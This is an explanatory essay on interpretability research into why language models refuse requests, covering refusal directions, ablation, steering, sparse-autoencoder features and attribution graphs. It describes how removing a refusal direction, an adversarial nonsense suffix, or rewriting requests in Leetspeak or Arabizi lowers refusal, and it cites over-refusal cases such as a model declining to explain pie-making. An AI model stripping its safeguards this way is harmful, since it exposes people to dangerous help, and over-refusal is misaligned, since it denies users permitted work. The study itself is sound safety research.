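# Explaining language model behaviour by natural features or by lists of triggers

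## What are the two kinds of explanation?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests and refuse some. Researchers explain behaviours like refusal, which occur on some inputs and not others, in two ways. One is to name a single property of the input that the model represents internally and acts on, such as the harmfulness of a request. The other is to list the words, topics or phrases that trigger the behaviour.

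*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a case in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which create toxic chloramine gas when mixed. The model will advertise either product alone. One can explain the refusal by a property, saying that the model classified the request as harmful and that it refuses harmful requests. One can also explain it by a list, saying that the request contained "bleach" together with "ammonia" and that this pair is among the things that make the model refuse. Both explanations fit the model's behaviour in these cases. They differ on a request about some other dangerous mixture, which the first explanation would cover but the second would cover only if that mixture were also on the list.

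### Inside a language model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and special characters. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

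At each position, the layers share a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. If z is the residual stream at one position, a layer first computes z′ = z + attention(z), where attention also uses earlier positions, and then z′ + MLP(z′). Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A vector of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction v is an arrow in that space, and if v has length 1, the dot product h · v measures how far an activation h points along it. The 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes a simple way to find a direction that matters to refusal. The method averages the model's activations at the last token over a set of harmful instructions, does the same for harmless instructions, and subtracts the second average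 from the first. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a refusal direction r. Ablation replaces each activation h with h − (h · r)r, which has no component along r. Steering adds a multiple of r to the activations to make refusal more likely, or subtracts one to make it less likely.

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. Features are hard to find in single neurons, each of which is one number inside an MLP, because neurons tend to respond to several kinds of input (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it encodes each concept as a combination of many neurons (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*).

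A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling these combinations apart. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the result as a sum,

z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b + ε,

where each v is the direction of one feature, each a is the strength of that feature on the present input, b is a constant and ε is the part of z that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training pushes ε towards zero and also pushes most of the a's to zero. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the autoencoder had 32 times as many features as z has numbers. The features come without names. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and describes what those texts have in common.

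Features differ greatly in how abstract they are. Feldhus and Kopf's examples range from words that start with "anti-" to financial terms and the names of capital cities. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a larger relative of the model above, the features most closely tied to one component of the refusal direction changed with depth. They concerned the content of requests at layer 9 ("step-by-step guides", "chemical reactions") and the language of refusing at layer 31 (apologies, safety warnings). So finding a feature that is active when the model refuses is not enough for an explanation by a single property. A feature can represent just the word "bomb", and an explanation that used it would amount to a trigger list with one entry.

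Developers build a chat model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. During finetuning, it trains further on a smaller body of chosen material and learns to act as an assistant and to refuse harmful requests. It may also learn to over-refuse, which means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Refusal mechanisms*, a set of experiments on Meta's early chat model Llama-2-7b-chat, reports an extreme case in which the model said its guidelines did not allow it to explain how to make a pie "or any other food item that can cause harm". Such replies have become much less common. Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal for its 2026 models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts related to its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

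A common test for over-refusal is XSTest, which pairs 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble unsafe requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it in the standard way, counting refusals on the safe prompts as over-refusals. Because the safe prompts are worded like harmful requests but are harmless, an explanation by words and an explanation by harmfulness should predict different responses to them.

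### The two forms

Let x be an input and let T₁, T₂, … Tₖ be conditions that x may or may not meet, such as "contains the word *arsenic*" or "is about firearms". Each condition is a trigger. A trigger list has the form:

the behaviour occurs on x exactly when T₁(x) or T₂(x) or … or Tₖ(x).

A feature explanation has the form:

the behaviour occurs on x exactly when f(x) > θ,

where f(x) is the strength with which the model represents one property of x, and θ is a threshold. If the property corresponds to a direction v, then f(x) is the dot product h(x) · v at some chosen layer and token position. If it comes from a sparse autoencoder, f(x) is one of the a's in the sum above.

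A model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so "exactly when" is too strict. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, therefore gave each prompt to a model ten times and recorded the share of refusals. In looser versions of the two forms, the behaviour is more likely when a trigger is present or when the value of f is higher.

A trigger in this sense can be a compound condition. For the cleaning advertisement, neither "bleach" nor "ammonia" works as an entry on its own, because the model will advertise either one. The entry has to be "bleach and ammonia together". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the word more narrowly. Its refusal triggers are the cues that remain in a harmful training example after the explicitly harmful words are deleted. In the wider sense, both those cues and the deleted words count as triggers.

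The formulas alone do not distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Any list can be turned into a "feature" that matches it on every input, by defining f(x) as the number of listed triggers present in x and setting θ to zero. Any feature can also be turned into a list of every input in some finite collection on which f exceeds the threshold. A feature explanation adds the claim that the model represents f and acts on it and, if the feature is to be a natural one, that f has a short description that covers new cases and does more than name the inputs that trigger the behaviour. This added claim can be tested.

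A list of triggers can be the better explanation. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, reported that in November 2026 OpenAI introduced stricter limits on what teenagers can ask about firearms, and that the limits apply even if the question "appears harmless". The correct explanation of a refusal under that rule is the topic and the user's age group. Someone who explained the refusal by the harmfulness of the question would wrongly predict that the model would answer a harmless one.

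### A worked example with six poisons

In an invented example, a model refuses questions about six poisons: arsenic, cyanide, strychnine, ricin, thallium and hemlock. Testers sent it ten questions about how to poison somebody with each substance, and it refused all sixty. They also sent it sixty questions about cooking and gardening, and it answered them all. One tester explains the refusals with a list of the six names. Another explains them with a single feature, "asks about poisoning", meaning that the person wants to know how to poison someone. Both explanations get all 120 cases right, so studying those cases further won't favour either one.

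The testers then think of two new questions. The first is how to poison somebody with aconite, which is not on the list. The second is why Victorian manufacturers coloured wallpaper with arsenic.

| Question | Prediction from the six names | Prediction from "asks about poisoning" |
|---|---|---|
| How to poison someone with arsenic | refuses | refuses |
| How to grow tomatoes | answers | answers |
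| How to poison someone with aconite | answers | refuses |
| Why wallpaper once contained arsenic | refuses | answers |

If the model refuses the aconite question and answers the wallpaper question, the list is wrong and the result is consistent with the feature. The reverse result favours the list. If the model refuses both, neither explanation is right as it stands, and perhaps the feature is broader than the tester thought, such as "mentions a poison". If it answers both, that would suggest that it refuses only when a listed name and a wish to poison someone occur together.

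The defender of the list can always repair it by adding aconite as a seventh entry and making an exception to the arsenic entry for the history of wallpaper. The repaired list fits all 122 cases, but it doesn't predict how the model will respond to questions about an eighth poison or about arsenic in old paintings. The defender of the feature can also cheat, by stretching the meaning of "asks about poisoning" after each surprising result until it fits. The comparison is meaningful only if both testers write down their predictions before they see the answers.

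Machine learning models often rely on cues that match a concept in familiar cases but not in new ones. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model would score well on photographs of anglers with their catch but poorly on photographs of fish in open water. The same review counts the ability to predict a network's behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", as a mark of understanding how it makes decisions. By that standard, the 120 original questions test very little, because the two explanations of the poison refusals make different predictions only on other inputs.

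### Many triggers, one feature

It would be a mistake to treat the two kinds of explanation as rivals in every case. A list describes what in the input leads to the behaviour, and a feature may describe what happens in between. The words "arsenic" and "cyanide" might each raise the strength of one internal feature, and that feature might produce the refusal. To write this down, let each T be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent:

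f(x) = w₁T₁(x) + w₂T₂(x) + … + wₖTₖ(x) + c(x),

with refusal when f(x) > θ. The weights w measure how strongly each trigger pushes the feature, and c(x) collects everything else that moves it. If every single weight exceeds θ and c is always zero, the list and the feature give the same predictions on every possible input. If a request to poison somebody raises c above θ by itself, the model will refuse the aconite question, and the list of six names is incomplete. If the weights are positive but smaller than θ, then "arsenic" makes refusal more likely without being enough for it, and the wallpaper question gets an answer. (A model's internal computation need not be a simple sum like this one, but the sum is enough to show how a partly correct list and a correct feature can coexist.)

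There is good evidence that refusal works roughly this way. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* hypothesises that many different harmful instructions lead to one intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once that feature is present. Lindsey and colleagues traced such a path in Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph, which shows how features contributed to one another and to the output for a single prompt. When somebody asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. Next comes a group of features for harmful requests and refusals, which makes the model more likely to begin its reply with "I".

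Across prompts, Lindsey and colleagues also found many features for other specific dangerous concepts, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, that feed more general features for harmful requests. The specific features are active mostly on ordinary pretraining-style text, while the general ones are active mostly in conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining and that finetuning then connects them. This is a hypothesis about training based on a finished model, but it would explain how a single response could come to have so many causes.

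Yeo and colleagues tested the connection by turning down features tied to particular categories of harm in Gemma-2-2B and measuring the effect on the refusal features that come later in the computation. The suppression rate was 0.48, compared with 0.05 when they turned down random features. The probability that the reply would begin with "I", as refusals in these models usually do, fell by 0.71, compared with 0.06 for random features. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 0.37, compared with 0.04. The harm features therefore affect refusal at least partly through the later refusal features.

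Zhang and colleagues studied the same question using single words. They took 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words, each with a harm word and a neutral word of matching length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They appended each word to each prompt and recorded the model's activations just before its reply. They then subtracted the activations for the neutral word from those for the harm word to find the shift due to the harm word. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the average shift had a cosine similarity between 0.82 and 0.96 with the average over all words, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Even words as different as "bomb" and "illegal" shifted the activations in nearly the same direction.

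The feature between the prompt and the behaviour need not be a general judgement of harm or closely resemble the prompt. For a prompt about hugging, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* found that a "sexual content" feature had the most influence on whether the model refused. A reader who saw only the prompt would probably not have listed "hugging" as a trigger.

### Evidence from outside and from inside

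Researchers gather evidence from outside the model by changing something in the prompt and counting how often the behaviour occurs in the replies. Zhang and colleagues appended one unrelated word associated with harm to 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered, and refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing one word with a synonym not associated with harm lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, whereas replacing a word that their method had marked as inert changed it by at most 2. These experiments show directly that individual words affect refusal when the request stays the same, which a "harmful request" feature unaffected by wording could not explain.

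Anyone who can send prompts to a model can do this kind of work, because it does not require access to the model's activations. It would be enough to choose between the predictions in the poison example, since testers need only ask about aconite and wallpaper. It cannot show whether the model has a feature for poisoning, because different internal processes could produce the same replies.

Users also see the behaviour of a whole product, which can include systems other than the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has classifiers, separate systems that screen its use. Anthropic expects these classifiers to keep blocking some harmless or borderline uses. Anyone who looked for the cause of Fable's blocked requests in the model's own features might be looking in the wrong system.

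Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and outsiders can sometimes read it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that this reasoning causally influences whether the model refuses. To locate the influence, the study cuts the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and has the model complete it ten times from there. For prompts where the outcome varies with the reasoning, an explanation that cites only the prompt's words or a property of the prompt is incomplete.

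Evidence from inside a model comes from its activations, which researchers can either read or change. From reading them, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports that the harmless queries a model rejects lie closer to its refusal triggers in activation space than the harmless queries it accepts. This is a correlation, and the closeness might not affect whether the model refuses. To test whether activations affect behaviour, researchers can change them by ablation or steering. Zhang and colleagues subtracted their shared direction from the activations on prompts with an inserted harm word, which removed between 41% and 92% of the rise in refusal, depending on the model. Adding the direction to the activations on the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points.

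I would not want to rank the two sorts of access too simply.

Intervention gives stronger evidence about causes, but the tools it depends on have gaps. Lindsey and colleagues compute their graphs on a more interpretable stand-in for the model, then check the results by intervening on the model itself. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

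An intervention can also succeed without showing what the feature represents. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* makes no claim about what its directions represent. It uses "refusal direction" as a convenient name, and the direction may stand for harm, danger or something that has no human description.

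## Is refusal controlled by a single feature?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) extended the 2024 post described above, arguing that a single direction controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each model, they found one direction they could remove to stop most refusals of harmful requests, or add to make the model refuse harmless ones. Later studies have found other directions with similar effects, as well as refusals that persist after the original direction is removed.

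### The experiment on thirteen models

The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find candidate directions, and 32 more of each to choose among them. Each candidate r is a difference in means, as described earlier, computed at one layer and one token position. The positions are those of the chat template, the fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply, where the model has processed the whole instruction but has not begun to answer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five such positions, which makes 160 candidates.

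To choose one, the researchers tested each candidate on the spare instructions. They measured how far removing it lowered refusal of harmful instructions, whether adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and how much removing it changed the model's predictions on harmless ones. Among the candidates that passed the second and third tests, they kept the one whose removal lowered refusal most. As a quick measure of refusal, they used the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reply begins with a token that usually opens a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

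They also excluded directions from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that late might represent little more than the word "I", and removing it would keep the model from writing a refusal without affecting whatever led to the refusal. The chosen directions came from layers between 26% and 78% of the way through the models.

Ablation is applied at every position and at every layer, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back into the residual stream. Addition, h′ = h + r, uses r at its full length and is applied at every position, but only at the layer that r came from. In two dimensions, with r = (2, 0), ablation turns the activation (3, 1) into (0, 1), and addition turns it into (5, 1).

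The main test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public set that covers ten categories, including fraud, hacking and disinformation. The researchers had not used any of them to find or choose the direction. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and a second model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each reply was safe. The models refused nearly all the instructions before ablation, and ablating the direction lowered refusal in every model. In Llama-3 8B, refusals fell from 95% to 1% and safe replies from 97% to 15%.

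The two measures can disagree because a reply may be harmless without being a refusal. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama-3 70B explained that there isn't any.

Adding the feature had the opposite effect in a test on 100 harmless instructions, causing refusals. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

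### What "necessary and sufficient" means here

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. It is necessary in that the model largely stops refusing harmful instructions when the direction is removed from its activations, and sufficient in that adding the direction makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The experiment can support these causal claims because the researchers changed the activations while keeping the prompts the same.

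Ablation left most of the models' other abilities intact, which suggests that it didn't stop them from refusing simply by damaging them. On tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic, every model except Qwen 7B and Yi 34B scored within the margin of error of its earlier results. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell in all 13 models, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. After ablation, Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so ablation did not work by blocking refusal phrases.

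Appending a particular string of nonsense text to harmful instructions stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing them. The string lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless instructions, whereas random strings of the same length left it high. This was one string in one model, but it suggests that the direction also matters when nobody edits the activations.

The direction can be necessary in this sense without being the only control, just as a car needs both a battery and fuel to start. The selection procedure returns only the best candidate direction, so it could not have revealed a second one. Arditi and colleagues describe the result as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract such directions.

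Base models, which are pretrained but not finetuned, offer some evidence about what the direction represents. When the researchers ran four base models on harmful and harmless instructions, the activations on the harmful ones already pointed along the refusal direction of the corresponding chat model. They conclude that finetuning makes use of an existing representation to produce refusals. This would be consistent with the direction representing harm or danger. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, so the representation could have been tied to refusal before finetuning.

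### Could other directions do the same job?

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by starting from a random direction and adjusting it step by step, instead of averaging activations. They adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

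They then searched for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction that one can make by adding a few basis directions together in non-negative amounts:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0.

The basis directions b are at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The definition leaves out negative amounts because subtracting a refusal direction reduces refusal.

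The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, and performance declined faster in smaller models. In Gemma-2-2B, results got much worse beyond four dimensions.

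Much of this is compatible with a single direction controlling refusal. Suppose that a model refuses when h · s, the activation's component along a control direction s, is greater than 6, and that a harmful request produces an activation of length 10 pointing straight along s. Removing a direction r whose cosine similarity with s is c leaves a component of 10(1 − c²) along s. If c = 0.8, this is 3.6 and the model answers, but if c = 0.5, it is 7.5 and the model still refuses. Removing any direction close enough to s will therefore stop the refusal, and together these directions fill a cone around s. Two of them can even be at right angles to each other, because if c² = 0.5 for both, removing either one leaves 5, which is below the threshold.

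This reply gets weaker as the cone gets larger. The squared cosines of five perpendicular directions with s cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is 0.2 or less. Removing that direction leaves 80% of the signal or more. A single linear control could produce a perfect five-dimensional cone only if losing a fifth of the signal were enough to stop a refusal. That might be true of borderline requests, but it is hard to believe of requests that a model refuses firmly. (Real models are not linear in this way, and later layers could magnify a small loss.)

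Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions work separately. Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix the outputs of earlier layers. The researchers found a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, removed each of the two in turn while the model processed 128 harmful instructions, and tracked the other through the layers. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

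They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer considered. When they added this requirement to the search, they found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Removing any one of these stopped refusals far more often than removing a random direction, although the effect shrank as they searched for more directions. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing any one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means.

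I find this the hardest result for the single-direction view to absorb, but there are two replies.

One reply concerns how Wollschläger and colleagues trained the directions. They used target responses produced by removing or adding the difference-in-means direction, so the search rewarded directions for imitating that direction's effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. The other reply is that independence, as they define it, covers only the two directions being compared. Both could still affect a third direction later in the model, and that third direction could be the one that controls refusal. This kind of search shows that a direction can control refusal, but not that the model uses it on ordinary prompts.

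Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, report that removing several directions, closely related to each other and to the difference in means, suppressed refusal more than removing one did in all eight models they tested. They take this to mean that refusal occupies a curved region of activation space. If so, one property could still underlie the refusals, but a single direction would describe it imperfectly.

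Refusal features can also be redundant across layers. Joad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Prakash and others that found "hydra" features, which stay inactive unless refusal features in earlier layers are suppressed. With these backups, the model may still refuse after an earlier feature is removed, which can make a real cause look unnecessary. But a backup need not be a second control if it writes to the same direction as the feature it replaces, and ablating that direction at every layer would remove the effect of both. Consistent with this, Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing difference-in-means directions from several layers together worked no better than removing one.

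### Do different kinds of refusal share a direction?

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from harmful instructions. Models also decline requests that are incomplete, require abilities they lack, or treat them as human, such as "Why did you hit me?" Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six concern safety or content policy, two concern the model's limits, two concern unclear or unanswerable requests, and one comes from XSTest. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

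In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling error cannot explain the differences, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95. The directions for safety categories were mostly more similar to one another than to those for other categories.

The choice of dataset probably explains part of the spread. The four categories about the model's limits and about unclear or unanswerable requests all came from the CoCoNot dataset. Their directions had similarities of 0.13 to 0.31 with a safety direction from a different dataset, WildGuardMix, but 0.55 to 0.72 with the safety direction from CoCoNot itself. If the directions represented only the reasons for refusing, the source of the safety prompts should have mattered much less.

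In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for wording and topic by writing 213 sets of four prompts. One prompt in each set asks about something the model cannot know, usually because the thing does not exist, and another asks for something that safety or privacy rules forbid. Each of these has a control, a minimally edited version that the model should answer. For example, one template asks how to find the phone number for a target, and the target differs across the four prompts. The researchers kept only sets on which all six models they used refused the first two prompts and answered the controls. The models were chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a copy of each that the researchers had finetuned to refuse on both grounds.

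Subtracting each control from its partner gave one direction for refusals from ignorance and another for refusals for safety. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also report that a common direction accounts for most of each, with projections of 0.92 to 0.95. This adds no new evidence, because they define the common direction as the one halfway between the two, so the projections follow from the cosine similarity by trigonometry. Even two unrelated directions would have projections of 0.71.

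They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell refused prompts from their controls. The results were lopsided:

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on refusals from ignorance | Accuracy on refusals for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals from ignorance | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Refusals for safety | 81–86% | 82–86% |

A probe trained on safety refusals worked about as well on refusals from ignorance as on safety refusals, but a probe trained on refusals from ignorance barely transferred to safety refusals (guessing would score 50%). Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more heavily on what the two kinds share. A simpler explanation may be that the ignorance prompts mostly name things that don't exist. A probe could score well on them just by detecting unfamiliar names, which wouldn't help on the safety prompts.

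Joad and colleagues added each of their 11 directions to the models' activations and tested the effect on the same 200 prompts, half of which the models should have declined. They had selected the prompts so that, without steering, each model refused half of each group. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should decline and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Most directions had a similar effect in the other two models, but the one for incomplete requests raised refusal only to 65–70% in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

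Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act on one shared control. Results at the highest strength are weak evidence for this, because once a model refuses nearly everything, differences between directions can't be seen. At a lower strength, Gemma refused at least 94% of the prompts it should decline with each of the 11 directions. But it refused 47% to 71% of the harmless prompts with the four directions unrelated to safety, compared with 96% to 100% with the other seven. The directions may act on the same control, but some affect it more than others.

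A small extension of the earlier calculation shows how directions can differ in angle and still have similar effects. Write each category's direction as

v = c s + √(1 − c²) u,

where s is the shared control and u is a part specific to the category, at right angles to s. If the specific parts of two categories are also at right angles to each other, the similarity between their directions is c². A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to c ≈ 0.71, so adding 10 units of either direction moves the activation about 7 units along s. With enough strength, either one will push the model past its threshold. Removing a direction is another matter. It takes away only half of a signal that lies along s, and a firm refusal can survive that.

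The ablation results fit this picture reasonably well. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from a single category stopped at most 14% of refusals on a test set drawn from all 11 categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of the categories stopped 46% on average. However, two directions computed from WildGuardMix stopped 2% and 76% of the same refusals. A direction may therefore fail to transfer because of the few prompts used to compute it, so the failure alone does not show that the model has separate mechanisms.

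After an effective safety direction was removed, Gemma refused 0% to 6% of prompts in four categories of unsafe or inappropriate requests, all of which it had refused before. It still refused 34% to 45% of prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety. Removing the direction therefore stopped more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety, but a substantial minority of them did not depend on it.

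Sparse autoencoders give a similar result for individual features. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked about 16,000 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, depending on the layer. Some of this overlap may arise because ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts. But the shared features also affected refusal. Adding the average direction of ten top features per category raised Gemma's refusal rate to between 71% and 100% on the prompts it should decline.

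### Does the direction hold in other settings?

Chat models often receive a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to be safe and avoid harmful content, and Arditi and colleagues found that ablation was much less effective when this prompt was included. After ablation, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 80% of 159 harmful requests without the system prompt and 23% with it. For the 70B model, the rates were 63% and 4%.

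Giving Qwen models the same system prompt made no significant difference, so the prompt's wording does not fully explain the result. Llama-2 appears to have another route to refusal that depends on its system prompt and remains largely intact when this direction is ablated. One point in favour of the single-direction view is that the researchers computed the direction from prompts without the system prompt. Ablating a direction computed with it might remove more of the refusal, but the direction would then no longer be the same in both settings.

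*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models on the same harmful requests written in different scripts. The models received 200 requests in Arabic, Hindi and English, and then again in Arabizi (Arabic in Latin letters and digits), ITRANS (a standard system for writing Hindi in Latin letters) and Leetspeak (English with digits in place of some letters). In the rewritten forms, the average refusal rate fell from 93% to 25% for Arabic, from 93% to 32% for Hindi and from 98% to 48% for English. The models seldom gave harmful answers to the rewritten requests. They mostly wrote about something else, even though many could identify the meaning of the request when asked.

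The models did refuse some rewritten requests, so the refusal direction can be tested on these. Bin Safi computed the direction from requests in the ordinary script and removed it while the model read the rewritten ones. Five combinations of model and script had enough refusals to measure. In the table below, "engaged" means that the model either answered or refused the request, rather than writing about something else.

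| Model | Script | Harmful requests engaged | Refusals tested | Refusals undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |

Random directions undid none. The drop from 100% to 29% within Gemma-2-9B is the most striking comparison, because it involves a single model.

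Changing the language did not have the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, directions computed in English, Arabic and Hindi had similarities of 0.81 to 0.98, and removing one language's direction undid 33% to 92% of refusals in another. A direction computed in English can therefore also apply in Arabic, yet account for few refusals in misspelled English.

Bin Safi proposes that models refuse through the usual mechanism when they read a rewritten script poorly and through some other mechanism when they read it well. The table shows a trend like this, but five cases are too few to establish it. Both Leetspeak cases are at the bottom of the table, so the kind of rewriting might matter more than how well the model reads it. Gemma-3-27B also fits the explanation poorly, because it engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests, yet removing the Arabic direction still undid almost half of its refusals.

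The 0% for Llama-3.2-3B is also weak evidence on its own, because removing the English direction undid only 22% to 30% of that model's refusals in ordinary English. And a model that has to decode "b0mb" may judge the request at a different layer or position from the one where researchers measured the direction, so a direction computed from Leetspeak requests might work better. These results are evidence against one fixed vector controlling refusal wherever it occurs, but they don't show whether the different routes converge later in the model.

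### What is single and what is plural

The best-supported version of the single-feature claim is that many refusals share a mechanism that controls whether the model refuses at all. Directions computed from very different prompts can change whether it refuses, and removing a good safety direction also reduces refusals unrelated to safety. The mechanism is not perfectly unified, since some refusals persist after researchers remove the direction they measured. The independent directions in Gemma-2-2B may also mean that more than one path leads to a refusal.

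The form that a refusal takes is clearly plural. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along each of their 11 directions on harmful prompts that it already refused, and had another model classify the reasons it gave. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, every refusal cited the model's own limits. With the direction for professional advice, every refusal cited safety or ethics. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the prompt as unclear. Asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered in this last way replied that it could not understand the question. The prompt was perfectly clear, so the reason a model states for refusing can be a poor guide to the cause. (The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for treating the model as human led most often to refusals on safety grounds.)

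Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and that its last layers then determine the grounds, an order they call commit-then-specify. They find that the common direction favours words such as "sorry" at the final layer, while the difference between the two kinds of refusal separates words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words about what is currently available. The component specific to refusals from ignorance stays near zero until the last few layers. The order is less certain than the distinction between the two kinds of refusal, because their probes showed the lopsided transfer between the two from the early layers on. A model might represent early on that a name is unfamiliar or that a request is dangerous, and only turn this into words in its late layers.

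The shared control is hard to describe as a representation of harmfulness, because it can be activated both by a question about poisoning someone and by a question about an invented person's phone number, and only the first is harmful. "The model is going to refuse" would be a more accurate description, but it nearly restates the behaviour it is meant to explain. Explaining a refusal by the harmfulness of the request also requires showing that the model represents harmfulness, possibly separately from refusal, and that this representation activates the control.

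## What in a prompt sets the refusal feature off?

If a refusal feature means only that the model is about to refuse, finding it doesn't show what in the prompt activated it. To learn that, researchers work backwards from the refusal towards the words of the request. Attribution graphs are the most detailed way to do this.

### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. For refusals by Claude 3.5 Haiku, that token is usually the "I" that opens the reply. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more interpretable copy of the model, called the replacement model, which keeps the original's attention parts but replaces its MLPs with features.

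These features come from a network called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs instead of reconstructing the activations at a single point. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The copy is imperfect. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore measure the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it, and add that difference back as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original. The corrected copy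 gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

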